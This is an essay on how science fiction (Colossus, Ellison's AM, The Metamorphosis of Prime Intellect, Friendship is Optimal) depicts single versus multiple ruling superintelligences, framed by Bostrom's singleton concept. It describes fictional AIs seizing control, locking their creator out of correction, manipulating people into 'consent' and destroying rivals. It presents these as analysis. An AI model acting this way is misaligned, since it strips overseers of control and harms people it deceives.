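# One Superintelligence or Many: How Science Fiction Ends, and What Its Readers in AI Took From It

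## What counts as one controlling mind or many

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Science fiction has featured such minds for more than half a century, and its writers disagree about how many there would be. Some stories end with a single mind in control of everything, while others show many superintelligences living side by side. Five bodies of fiction explore the question at length: Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*; Iceman's My Little Pony fan fiction *Friendship is Optimal*; Vernor Vinge's Zones of Thought novels; Iain M. Banks's Culture series; and Charles Stross's two Eschaton novels, together with his *Accelerando*. People who study and build AI argue over the same question, and some of them have written about these books.

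Sorting the stories properly requires a definition based on power, because counting the minds doesn't work. A world may hold a billion minds, one of which decides everything that matters. A story may also feature a single machine that seems supreme but has a rival it hasn't discovered.

### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world is multipolar if several independent agencies hold power at the highest level and none can overrule all the others. A world's polarity is whether it is a singleton or multipolar.

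Whether something counts as a singleton depends on which other powers can affect it. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they lay too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to interfere. The plot of at least one well-known series of novels about a machine takeover depends on the possibility of alien interference.

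Very different arrangements can count as a singleton. A democratic world republic would be one, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Two further forms on Bostrom's list have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced people and cultures come to accept the same basic values, and those values, together with everyone who holds them, make up an "agency" in a broad sense. The other is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose a code requires its followers to favour one another. While few people have adopted it, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, the outsider does better by joining, and the code may spread until everybody follows it. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole society, that society is a singleton.

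These last two forms stretch the idea, and it is fair to wonder whether they break it. A dictator has police. A population that merely agrees has nothing of the kind, so what protects the shared values against a newcomer who rejects them? Bostrom supposes that *all* sufficiently advanced agents converge, in which case no capable dissenter ever turns up. But then the stability of the whole arrangement hangs on a claim about what advanced minds are like, and the claim could be false. (Banks's Culture, where many superintelligent Minds run things on broadly shared values, is the hard case in fiction.)

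On his account, the examples on the list belong together because every singleton can solve global coordination problems, where everybody would be better off if all held back, but anybody who held back alone would be worse off. The entry on the term in the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a similar standard, under which humanity would count as a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent.

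A singleton can contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants may set its goals by vote. A machine singleton could also enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, while people barely noticed it. It might deliberately create variety if that served its goals. Bostrom warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy, rigid and intrusive, since only some would be like that. *Singleton*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where many of the people who worry about advanced AI first gathered, adds that a singleton doesn't have to support a civilisation and may obliterate the one it finds.

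A novel can have many independent characters, human and artificial, and still depict a singleton if one agency would win any dispute it chose to enter. A reader has to judge this from the story's disputes. Peace and prosperity are weak evidence either way, because an unobtrusive ruler and a stable balance among equals can look much the same when nothing is in dispute.

### What a singleton would be good for, and what it would cost

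The standard argument for a single controlling mind is that it could prevent arms races. Two states that distrust each other may both prefer that neither builds a new weapon. But each fears being the only one without it, so both build it, and both end up poorer even if no war follows. An agency above them that can inspect and punish removes their reason to build.

Bostrom gives three more problems of this kind. Without a singleton, colonists may race outward into space and use up its resources in the process, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. A single state or a small elite may gain a decisive technology and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth. That state or elite might well found a singleton itself, but one that already existed could have shared the gains more fairly. Finally, evolution among future beings may not favour traits that anybody values, and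 a singleton could change which traits competition rewards.

The main reason against is that the singleton may turn out bad. States turn bad too, but a bad state has neighbours. It may fall behind them and lose out, or they may invade. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions leak in, and the sight of a better-run country next door gives reformers something to point to. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these correctives operates, and the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A good singleton could hedge by keeping an assortment of different societies going inside itself. There are lesser costs as well. An extra layer of government may be wasteful, and an attempt to impose a singleton by force on a world of armed powers could be a catastrophe in its own right. (So could an attempt to stop one from forming.)

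The benefits and dangers of a single ruler both come from its power. An agency strong enough to end every arms race is also strong enough to remove every check on itself, and one too weak to remove those checks probably can't end every arms race. A story in which the ruler brings peace without that danger therefore has to explain why the ruler stays decent. Why there is only one ruler is a separate question, although plots often treat the two questions as one.

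Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this "more likely true than not", but gives no probability. He argues partly from history. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nations to international bodies, and if that trend continues it ends in a singleton. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI might help a singleton to form, whereas widespread cryptography might hinder the more centralised kinds. A disaster could create the political will, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton might last for ever if its security technology could stop internal challengers from emerging.

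The historical part of the argument is weaker. Political units have grown, but the number of independent powers at the top has never fallen to one, and neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations has been able to overrule a great power that refused to obey. The last step, to a single power, may well differ in kind from the earlier ones. The hypothesis is also only that a single power will emerge "eventually", which allows for centuries of many powers first, so a novel set among rival superintelligences needn't contradict it.

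### Getting there first

In most fiction about superintelligence, trends in government play little part, and a single mind usually emerges through a sudden lead. Bostrom also mentions this route, in which one agency makes a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in technologies that bear on its own security. An advantage large enough to do this is a first-mover lead.

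In ordinary industries, companies that fall behind copy the leaders and the gap closes. The usual explanation for how a lead in AI could become so large is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, or builds better AI, faster and faster. LessWrong lists an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion as a candidate singleton.

A toy calculation shows how an intelligence explosion widens a small head start. Suppose that an AI takes twelve months to double its own ability, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It doubles at month 12, month 18, month 21, month 22.5 and so on. A rival of the same design starts three months later. At month 13 the leader has doubled once and the rival not at all, so the leader is twice as able. Shortly before month 24 the leader has doubled six times and the rival twice, so the leader is sixteen times as able,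 although the rival is still only three months behind. If every doubling took twelve months, the leader would never be more than one doubling ahead.

The numbers are invented, and nothing real follows such a curve for long, since this one reaches infinity at month 24. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the doublings slow down and the gap stays modest. Even an enormous gap only makes a singleton possible, because the leader must also want to stop its rivals and be able to reach them. If the leader has no interest in what others build, the world stays multipolar or soon becomes so.

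### Four questions for a story

Polarity in a work of fiction comes down to four questions.

- Who can overrule whom?
- What stops a rival from arising?
- Can anyone undo the arrangement?
- What happens to humans?

Asking who can overrule whom shows how power is structured at a given moment, and the best evidence is a scene in which two parties want incompatible things and one of them gets its way. Asking about rivals shows what mechanism, if any, prevents a second ruler. If nothing does, the world has one ruler only for the time being, and that ruler lacks the first of the two powers in the definition. Asking whether anyone can undo the arrangement tests whether it lasts, since an author may call a regime eternal in one chapter and topple it in the next book.

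What happens to humans in a story doesn't depend on whether one mind or many are in control, so the two need separate questions. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and the same goes for worlds with many powers. Readers tend to remember how a story treated people and infer from that how many rulers it had, as if one had to mean tyranny and several had to mean freedom.

### Colossus and AM

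Two Cold War stories are a good first test because both begin with several machines and end with one. They are D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), and Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (March 1967).

In Jones's novel, the United States of North America hands its nuclear arsenal to a computer, Colossus, believing that an unemotional machine nobody can switch off will make war less likely. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and the Soviets admit it. Each computer asks for a line to the other, and the two governments agree. The machines begin with mathematics and are soon trading theories that no human can follow. Alarmed, the two leaders cut the line. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and each refuses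 to shoot down the incoming missile until the line is restored. The leaders give in, and by the end of the novel Colossus has proclaimed its control of the world.

That exchange of missiles shows that the machines can overrule the governments, which want the line closed but have to let it open. Before the exchange, the two superpowers could have been counted as the controlling minds. Afterwards they take orders. They turn their arsenals on the countries that have not yet submitted, and on the machines' instructions the Soviets kill Guardian's own chief designer, who has become redundant. Neither computer ever overrules the other, and they merge. *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, an entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* (SFE), describes the film as ending with two computers in charge as a single entity. Counting machines would therefore give the wrong answer, because the two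 sets of hardware, on two continents, act as one agent.

Colossus has absorbed its only machine rival, and it suppresses its human rivals through threats and surveillance. It taps the hotline between Moscow and Washington, and its cameras and microphones follow its maker, Charles Forbin, nearly everywhere. When technicians secretly tamper with the warheads, Colossus finds out and detonates one in its silo.

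Neither computer has a first-mover lead, because the two come into operation at about the same time and neither pulls away. Something like an intelligence explosion may be under way once they start trading theories, and Colossus later orders a still more advanced computer to be built, but by then it has already taken over the world. In the film, Forbin concludes that its only real power lies in the missiles. Its makers gave it control of them, so it needed no decisive breakthrough of its own. Jones thus arrives at a single ruler by a different route from most later fiction.

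One test of a single controlling mind is whether anyone can undo it. A January 1967 Kirkus review quoted the novel's phrase "no human being can touch Colossus", and every attempt at sabotage in the novel fails. SFE describes the film's fused machine as "likely to stay that way". In the second of Jones's two sequels, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), Colossus is immobilised at the start, and the Martians, who wanted it out of the way, have come for half of Earth's oxygen. A group of humans gets it running again. According to EBSCO's reference article *The Colossus Trilogy*, Colossus then negotiates a gentler supply of oxygen to Mars and remains humanity's guardian until humans have learned enough to guard themselves.

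SFE's *Jones, D F* rightly criticises the sequels for diluting the first book's warning, but they also illustrate the proviso about reach. Colossus had overwhelming power over everyone on Earth but none over the Martians, who could switch it off, so it was never a singleton. A reader who stops after the first book can't know this, and would confidently answer no to the question about permanence.

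Colossus offers humans peace on its own terms. TCM's database page *The Forbin Project* reproduces the film computer's broadcast to the world, in which it says, "Obey me and live or disobey me and die." It kills thousands and plans to clear an island of its inhabitants to make room for the new computer. It also does what its builders wanted, since the arms race is over and no state can start a war. Both the strongest argument for a singleton and the strongest argument against one apply to Colossus. When Forbin is told that he will one day come to love Colossus, he answers "Never!" The novel's ending is less certain than the film's, closing on the same word with a question mark.

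Ellison's story starts from almost the same place. The United States, Russia and China each build a vast underground computer to run a world war too complicated for generals, and the three become one, called AM. The story covers this too briefly to settle how it happens. LitCharts' study guide, *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, describes the computers linking themselves into a single entity, while other readers think the American machine wakes first and absorbs the other two. The second reading would make AM a case of first-mover advantage, because absorption needs only one machine that is ahead, whereas a merger needs some reason for all three to agree.

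After that AM kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. It has no rivals, because no machine exists outside it and nobody is left to build one, and no one in the story can remove it. The five do thwart it once. After more than a century Ted, the narrator, realises that AM can stop them from killing themselves but not from killing one another. To end their suffering, he and Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM cannot bring the dead back, and it turns all its rage on Ted, who survives as a shapeless thing without a mouth. AM still has both powers in the definition of a singleton, which concern supremacy and the *major* features of a domain. The killings might disqualify it only on the strictest wording, that no other entity can thwart the machine's plans.

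Colossus and AM have nearly the same origin and the same polarity, at least in the case of the first *Colossus* book. But Colossus intends to manage humanity for ever, while AM has killed almost everyone. They have different motives. Colossus is still pursuing the defence mission its makers gave it, whereas AM hates its makers for giving it a mind and nothing to do with it except wage war.

Both writers also assume, without defending it, that machines built by enemy states to fight or deter each other would end up on the same side. Jones makes this more plausible than Ellison does. Colossus and Guardian have much the same task, to prevent an attack, and they find in mathematics a language that no one else can follow, so it makes sense that each might prefer the other to its owners. But two defence computers with opposite loyalties could just as well have gone on deterring each other, as the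 two governments had. The world would then have stayed multipolar, with machines in charge instead of presidents.

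## The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect: one machine bound by three laws

Enemy governments built Colossus and AM for war. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the computer scientist who builds Prime Intellect, Lawrence, refuses to work for the military and forbids the machine to hurt anyone. It still takes over more thoroughly than Colossus did. A general who has just met it says that it "makes Colossus look like a pocket calculator".

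Lawrence's safeguard is the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for his robot stories. In the novel they come to this:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. It must obey humans, unless they tell it to harm another human.
3. It must keep itself ready for action and protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

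An owner's orders count for more than a stranger's under the Second Law, but the First Law protects everybody equally.

### From a briefcase to the world's arsenals

Lawrence has spent years teaching a series of talking computers when the chip manufacturer ChipTec offers him a discovery it hasn't found a use for. The Correlation Effect lets two chips up to a few miles apart signal to each other instantly, without the signal crossing the space between them. Lawrence plans a machine with ten million such chips and calls it Prime Intellect. He keeps the source code secret so that nobody can remove the laws and use the machine to guide missiles.

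The laws are first tested when a gunman opens fire in a television studio. Prime Intellect refuses to appear on air with Lawrence again, and when he threatens to order it to, it says that it cannot, since the First Law overrides the Second. Lawrence considers using the Debugger, a tool for inspecting and editing the machine's concepts, to delete its link between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of its first independent act to do so.

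The takeover begins with a threat to Prime Intellect. The military want weapons, Lawrence won't supply them, and ChipTec decides to close the project in two months. Prime Intellect has been working on the Correlation Effect as a low priority, but the problem becomes urgent once Lawrence's job and its own existence are at stake. It asks him for the company's classified test data. In less than a minute it works out a new physics, in which the effect has unlimited range and can move matter as well as signals. It moves Lawrence's briefcase into the air above a table but forgets to hold it up, so it falls. A little later it teleports the general across the site.

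Lawrence opens the Debugger and adds rules. The machine accepts that it may not alter a person's body or position without permission, and that it may not read people's minds to predict what they will do. When he tries to ban it from using any technology on a person's surroundings without permission, the First Law blocks the change. Lawrence realizes that Prime Intellect has gone exploring and found a hospital. He could still trip the circuit breakers in the basement, which he thinks has a good chance of killing the machine, but he loves it and can't bring himself to do it.

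In the hospital, a nurse has just given a fatal dose of morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with cancer. Her regular nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has been stealing her painkillers for years, so Caroline has none of the tolerance recorded on her chart. The machine squeezes her heart to keep the blood moving, takes out the morphine molecule by molecule, and removes the tumours. It can't watch over her and study medicine at the same time, so it copies its circuits into a block of scrap silicon and gains nearly ten times its original power in about twenty minutes. Using a medical encyclopaedia from the hospital, it then identifies Caroline's underlying problem as old age, which will happen to every human being unless something stops it.

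The military act too late to stop Prime Intellect. The general's gun vanishes as he pulls the trigger. His colleague calls in a nuclear strike, and Prime Intellect tells him that it has replaced every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one. No government agreed to this or can reverse it. Prime Intellect has gained its lead over every human rival in a few hours, as much through a discovery about physics as through self-improvement. Williams remarks later in the book that some other computer scientist would have built such a machine if Lawrence hadn't. If so, a single ruler was inevitable, and only its character depended on who built it first.

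### What each law adds

Most of what the machine does follows from the second half of the First Law, which forbids it to allow harm. A doctor who can't cure a cancer does no wrong by failing to cure it, but each new ability lets the machine prevent more of the world's suffering, and the law then obliges it to do so. Gaining abilities also helps prevent harm, so the law requires the machine to keep growing. A machine that was only forbidden to harm people could have let Caroline die and stayed in its warehouse. On the novel's home page, Williams says Lawrence's mistake was not realising how much harm a superintelligence could perceive, or what it might have to do about it.

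The Third Law plays a smaller part, mostly early in the story. Williams never names it as the motive for solving the Correlation Effect, but a machine with no duty to preserve itself would have had less reason to hurry. Once every life depends on Prime Intellect, the law is hardly needed, because protecting people requires protecting the machine.

Curing people one at a time leads to what the novel calls the Change, in which the machine moves humanity into Cyberspace, a simulated existence that it controls completely. According to the TV Tropes entry *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, it does this to prevent anyone from coming to any harm. Williams explains in *Technical Background* that he made this plot possible by assuming the universe is itself a big computer, so a machine that masters the Correlation Effect can rewrite it.

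People in Cyberspace can take any body they like, or none, and they can't die. The one exception Williams describes among trillions is Caroline, who is angry at having been restored to youth. She contracts rabies and stays dead for fifty-six hours, until the machine realises that it can't repair her nervous system and rebuilds her from an earlier state. It then prevents anyone from dying that way again.

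Under the Second Law the machine must also give people what they ask for. This makes it a strange ruler, with no preferences to impose and no interest in taxes or borders. But it controls every resource, since people no longer need to get anything from each other. It must grant even self-destructive requests unless the First Law gives it grounds to refuse, and those requests eventually end the arrangement.

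### The lock-out

Caroline and Lawrence meet nearly six centuries after the Change, and Williams uses their conversation to explain how the machine makes decisions. For each law, it divides the impact under that law of taking an action by the impact of not taking it. The result is called the Action Potential, and when it falls below one, the machine has to act.

The fraction explains why Lawrence can't correct his own creation. While Prime Intellect was saving Caroline, it shut him out of the Debugger, and since then he has been able to look but not change anything. Prime Intellect treats a request to edit its laws as an order under the Second Law, which gives way to the First whenever the machine detects a danger to people. An edit might leave it less able to save somebody, while a refusal would only frustrate its maker, so the First Law requires it to refuse. The better it becomes at saving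 lives, the more dangerous any edit looks to it. The episode with the sniper had already shown the same ranking on a small scale, when Lawrence could still have changed it.

The same reasoning leads Prime Intellect to stop every other civilisation. At the time of the Change there were four hundred worlds with alien life, whose inhabitants far outnumbered humanity. Prime Intellect has made them "inactive", which Lawrence insists is different from dead, though he admits that they have little chance of waking. It fears that the aliens might one day learn to do to humans what it has done to them, which Lawrence calls "a very small risk of a very great harm". Because Lawrence defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens, the machine counts the harm of stopping the aliens as zero. Leaving them alone carries some chance of catastrophe for humans, so the machine has to act however small that chance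 is. Lawrence has argued against the decision without success.

Prime Intellect now runs as billions of copies in a hierarchy where only a higher copy can restart one that crashes. Although there are trillions of human minds and billions of machine minds, everything important still depends on the single copy at the top. The only other civilisations that might have challenged it are switched off.

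### How two people talk it to death

Lawrence tells Caroline that he would have smashed the machine if he had suspected what it would become. She doesn't believe him, and she is right, because he had stood in the console room, understood the possible consequences and left the breakers alone. She came to accuse him of genocide and expected a god, but she finds a lonely man watching numbers he can't change.

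Caroline sees from those numbers where the machine is weak. Prime Intellect has never settled what a human being is. Once people could change or discard their bodies, it could no longer identify them by anatomy, so it came to treat as human anything that began in a human body and kept giving it things to do. She notices that this is circular, because the laws require the machine to serve humans and it recognises humans by the fact that it serves them.

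The hard cases are people who have had the machine stimulate their brains' pleasure centres, neuron by neuron, until they do nothing else for ever. Lawrence's rule against reading minds doesn't prevent this, because the person names each neuron. If these people are no longer human, the machine has let them die, and the Change is to blame. AnneMarie is one of them. Caroline belongs to the Death Jockeys, who arrange painful deaths for themselves under contracts that keep the machine from intervening if they change their minds. She had driven AnneMarie insane under a contract with no time limit. That one event cut the Action Potential for reversing the Change from thirty-seven to about twelve, and the figure is down to 4.6 by the time Caroline sees it.

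She tells the machine that she hasn't been human since the Change, because a human being needs something to resist or work for, and the number falls to 3.8. She adds that people like AnneMarie can never come back and that, given endless time, everyone will fall into the same trap, so in the long run the Change will destroy more people than it saved. The number settles at 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees with her, and it drops to 1.002. Then he asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre.

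At 0.999 Prime Intellect has to reverse the Change, but there aren't enough resources. As Lawrence predicted, the top copy runs into a First Law conflict that has no solution, and there is no higher copy to restart it. The island and its sky disintegrate, along with the minds of the two people who caused this.

Caroline's argument isn't very good. If each person has a fixed yearly chance of falling into the trap, the proportion who escape shrinks towards zero. At one chance in a thousand, a little over a third would still be free after a thousand years, and fewer than one in twenty thousand after ten thousand. But if people get better at resisting over the centuries, some may never fall. Caroline also doesn't explain why a limit on artificial pleasure couldn't have worked. After AnneMarie, the machine required a time limit in every Death Jockey contract, and the corresponding fraction rose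 from 0.99 back to 1.06.

Her own journey also counts against her claim that there is nothing left to work for. To reach Lawrence, who lives behind an obstacle course he designed, she built a boat from scrap and spent 186 days crossing about 6,000 kilometres of sea. She was so absorbed in the task that she nearly forgot why she had begun it. She would reply that none of it mattered, since she couldn't die.

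Such an argument can work despite the lock-out because Lawrence and Caroline can still influence what Prime Intellect believes, and its code applies to the facts as it sees them. Prime Intellect closed the Debugger to Lawrence, and neither of them can change its code, but it still listens to him, and its beliefs about human beings depend partly on what they tell it. Lawrence has a special standing with it, and it treats Caroline as a bellwether for everyone else.

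### Two endings

In the last chapter, Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and apparently mortal on an Earth with no other people and almost no trace of civilisation. Lawrence believes it is the real Earth because the shadows show diffraction, the slight bending of light around an edge, which the machine's simulations left out. The two have children, and Caroline keeps technology from their descendants.

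On a straightforward reading, this is the end of the singleton. It fell without a rival, failing the part of Bostrom's definition that requires an agency to prevent internal threats to its supremacy. As far as the pair can tell, they are the only two people left of the trillions who existed before that conversation.

Williams, the novel's author, suggests the other reading in the commentary *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, which asks what would follow if the pair woke up in Cyberspace in an "unwritten Chapter 9". Prime Intellect would then never have broken down, and it would have ruled throughout. It would have learned that it can't rely on what people *think* they need, and the empty Earth would be its attempt to give them what they do need, a life that they might lose. It might next try a controlled forgetting, so that people could live through such things again.

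The diffraction hardly helps to decide between the readings. A machine that left such a detail out of one world could put it into another, especially if it wanted the inhabitants to believe the place was real. Lawrence warns that there aren't enough resources to undo the Change, which counts somewhat against a real Earth, though restoring one planet with two people on it is a much smaller job than restoring everything. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams says that his planned sequel assumes that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, but adds that it won't be quite so simple. On the novel's home page, updated in 2017, he described it as about half complete. Readers can still prefer the novel as it stands, but nobody inside the story could tell whether the singleton had fallen or had decided to hide.

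### What Williams thinks went wrong

Williams wrote his commentary after people had begun planning seriously for smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, in which one Friendly AI acts as an operating system for the physical world, belongs to that discussion. Williams borrows its terms to criticise Lawrence's engineering. The Three Laws don't distinguish the short-term goals of a particular job from what he calls "supergoals", which define a machine's reason for existing and its ethics. Prime Intellect has only short-term goals, framed around what people want at the moment. He thinks this might be enough for a machine built to pass as human in conversation, but not for one with godlike power.

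This diagnosis is fair but incomplete. In the novel, the First Law governs everything and nothing in it is temporary, but it lacks any account of what harm is or what people's lives are for. A machine could keep its temporary goals separate from its governing ones and still have "prevent all harm" as its highest goal.

Williams blames Lawrence as well as the laws. The design would have allowed Lawrence to install a better ethical system, but he had little of one himself, and he let the machine continue when he might have stopped it.

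The commentary also takes back some of the machine's power. Williams doesn't accept that even an entity on Prime Intellect's scale would be free of error, because it would have to understand and control everything perfectly. He points to his short story "Passages in the Void", in which the machines are as friendly as anyone could wish, but the universe limits what they can know and do, and a mistake wipes out the human race. He thinks it "very likely" that real machines would end up closer to those than to Prime Intellect, so their ethics had better include some way of managing risk. Prime Intellect makes slips of its own, from the dropped briefcase to the fifty-six hours of rabies, but its power lets it repair them. Take away the power to undo a mistake, and a well-meaning ruler becomes a good deal more frightening. (Having several machines doesn't save anyone in "Passages in the Void".)

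Williams's last complaint would apply even if the machine worked flawlessly. He argues that happiness is a state whereas life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a puzzle because solving it changes them. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that they could barely hide their boredom while thousands of dollars changed hands. Immortals who never stop growing would run out of room to grow, so he thinks any stable future would need some "un-growth", perhaps gradual forgetting, which people would find unpleasant. Machines could instead rewire people to be content with nothing happening, but he doubts that such people would still be human, or even alive.

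### Which fault does the damage?

A second Prime Intellect would not have helped Caroline if it had emerged on the same afternoon with the same laws and Lawrence's definition of a human. The two machines would have agreed about her heart, the nuclear weapons and the aliens, and she would have been just as immortal under either. This weakens the conclusion the novel invites, that nobody should rule everything. Bostrom argues that a bad state is tolerable partly because people can leave it, but under the First Law neither machine could have let Caroline go anywhere she might die. Two machines with different definitions might have treated the aliens better, if one of them counted aliens as people. They might also have gone to war, each seeing the other as a threat to those it protected.

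Better goals would have prevented more of the damage. If "human" had covered anyone who thinks and feels, stopping four hundred worlds would have looked like the worst crime available. If the First Law had allowed an informed adult to refuse rescue, Caroline could have died at 106, or whenever she liked afterwards. But Lawrence had no idea he was writing rules that would govern the universe, and Williams himself thinks people are poor judges of what they need. Someone who has to get every definition right the first time will probably get one wrong.

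The ability to correct the machine matters most. Williams writes that Lawrence's "real failure" is building something that "prevents him from fixing what is wrong". With a working Debugger, Lawrence would have restarted the aliens, as he had already tried to persuade the machine to do. But the lock-out follows from the badly written goals, because Lawrence ranked obedience below the prevention of harm and made no exception for orders to change the ranking. Removing the lock-out would not have been safe in itself, either. If Lawrence alone could edit Prime Intellect, he would rule the universe, and by Williams's account he isn't fit to.

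Because a single machine rules everyone, each of these mistakes affects everyone. The laws also lead to that single rule, since a machine that must prevent all harm can't allow another power that might cause some. Williams's complaint about growth is different because it concerns how much the machine provides, and a dozen machines that provided as much would leave people with just as little to do.

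## Friendship is Optimal: one optimizer that shuts out its rivals

Hanna, who builds the machine in *Friendship is Optimal*, understands what she is starting better than Lawrence did, and she goes ahead because she thinks somebody else would do worse. The story is fan fiction about the cartoon series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. A writer under the name Iceman published it in late 2012, after readers on LessWrong helped edit it. Hanna's machine is an optimizer, a system that picks whatever actions best achieve a fixed goal. Its goal is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies".

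### From a toy licence to the galaxies

Hanna, one of the world's leading experts on AI, runs a games company called Hofvarpnir Studios. In the studio's previous game, *The Fall of Asgard*, an AI played Loki. The studio shut the AI down after it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. When the toy company Hasbro wants an official My Little Pony online game, *Equestria Online*, Hanna builds a second AI, CelestAI, to run it. She models CelestAI on the show's Princess Celestia and gives it a single goal.

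Hanna's game company doesn't need a superintelligence to sell a pony game. According to TV Tropes' entry on the story, one of her main reasons for building CelestAI is to prevent a badly programmed AI from destroying humanity. Her research is on the web for anyone to use, and Loki has shown her how such a project can go wrong. There are hints that she foresees most of what CelestAI will do and accepts it as the best outcome available before something less friendly wins. Events partly prove her right. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI, and CelestAI destroys it just before it releases an artificial plague that would pull every human face into something like a smile.

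CelestAI starts by attracting customers to *Equestria Online*, which opens in 2011 on a cheap tablet called the PonyPad. Each player gets a "shard", a private region whose landscape and inhabitants she designs to suit that player. The game's revenue pays for hardware that makes her more capable. She opens Equestria Experience centres and invents a way to move a person's mind permanently into the game, a process that destroys the body. Hanna's colleague Lars dislikes CelestAI's uploading deal, but he goes along with it for the money and the chance to take credit for the idea.

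Many of the first people to "emigrate" are dying. CelestAI finds a reason that persuades each of the others. David is lonely and has no luck with women, so she appeals to that. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to a centre. As people leave essential but unrewarding jobs, life outside gets worse, which gives everyone else another reason to go. Lars finds that his fortune buys less and less. After a few decades only one man is left on Earth, and he dies after refusing to upload.

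CelestAI then turns the planet, and everything still living on it, into computing hardware to run Equestria. She moves on to the rest of the solar system, the Milky Way and other galaxies. She is immortal, so she can keep expanding for the very long time this takes without faster-than-light travel.

CelestAI takes decades to do what Prime Intellect did in an afternoon. She sometimes uses nanotechnology, but she relies mostly on speed and an inhuman knowledge of psychology. Almost everyone who ends up under her rule has agreed to go.

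CelestAI is less patient with competitors. When she finds that other researchers are trying to build an AI, she breaks into every website she can find that has a copy of Hanna's research and deletes it. She also persuades as many programmers with the necessary knowledge as she can to emigrate. They get a life designed to please them, but they can no longer work for a rival, because CelestAI controls any computer they use.

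There is also no one left who could undo the arrangement. The studio could switch Loki off because Loki had not yet advanced far enough to prevent it. By the end, Hanna herself has uploaded and lives in Equestria as Princess Luna, Celestia's sister.

### What counts as consent

Hanna adds restrictions to CelestAI's goal, and two parts of CelestAI's programming matter most to the plot. A built-in definition of "human" determines whose values CelestAI has to satisfy, and a consent requirement limits what she may do to those people in the process.

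CelestAI may not upload a human, or alter a human mind, unless the person agrees in speech or writing, and she may not coerce anybody into agreeing. She follows this rule literally, so the right words count even if the person doesn't understand what will follow or isn't in a fit state to decide. She gives Lars a virtual beer at an Experience centre, gets him drunk (apparently by putting much more alcohol into his blood than one beer would), and talks him into agreeing. Her programming also defines "coercion", and the definition lets her arrange events until a person wants to go. Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, and she replies that it doesn't meet her definition.

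The rule also covers changes made after uploading, with much the same result. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then asks CelestAI to alter his mind so that he enjoys it. Afterwards he complains that she could have arranged for him to reach this decision by himself, and she stares at him until he realises that she did.

Still, the rule that people must agree to be uploaded does constrain CelestAI. She never uploads the last man, though she would plainly like to, and without the rule she could have uploaded everyone years earlier. The rule's weakness is that she can keep asking, and anyone who agrees once cannot get the old body back. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, that she had a one in twenty chance of persuading a given person each month. After ten years, only about one person in five hundred would still not have agreed. A machine that learned from each attempt would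 do better.

The rule is also narrow, since it applies only to a person's own upload and own mind. It gives nobody a say when the neighbours leave, when the power stations lose their staff, or when CelestAI erases a competitor's work. No one in the story ever agrees to a singleton, which comes about as a by-product of billions of separate agreements about something else.

### The aliens

The definition of "human" matters little in the early years, because the only candidates on Earth are ordinary people, who all fit it. It becomes important when CelestAI finds life elsewhere.

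CelestAI comes across an alien species that most people wouldn't call human, but it meets the definition in her programming, so she takes its members in and must then satisfy their values as she does everyone else's. She sees species that don't meet the definition as useful atoms, like the animals and plants on Earth after the last man died, and she destroys them to build more of Equestria.

CelestAI either counts a species as human or gives its members no weight at all. A species with language, families and a fear of death would get no weight if it lacked one feature that Hanna happened to write down. Its members couldn't refuse either, since only a "human" can give or withhold consent. TV Tropes says Hanna forgot to consider such species when she wrote the limits on CelestAI's behaviour.

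Hanna's definition of "human" is wider than Lawrence's and includes some aliens, but the aliens it excludes fare worse. Prime Intellect only wanted to make the aliens its definition excluded harmless, while CelestAI wants their matter. A more generous definition would have saved more species, but not those still outside it, as long as CelestAI could always use more matter.

### Why there is only one

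The plot amounts to an argument that a world with CelestAI will have a single ruler. Part of the argument is about the machine, and part is about its builder.

CelestAI wants to satisfy human values as much as she can. With more matter she can run more of Equestria for longer, so she always has a use for it. An optimizer with a different goal would want the same matter for something else, and it might attack her. It is easiest to deal with before it has grown. A fixed goal, even one as harmless as making My Little Pony fans happy, is enough to lead her to this conclusion without malice or love of power. Omohundro (2008) made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, four years before the story. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, such as improving themselves and acquiring resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so a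 system with a harmless goal may still do harm.

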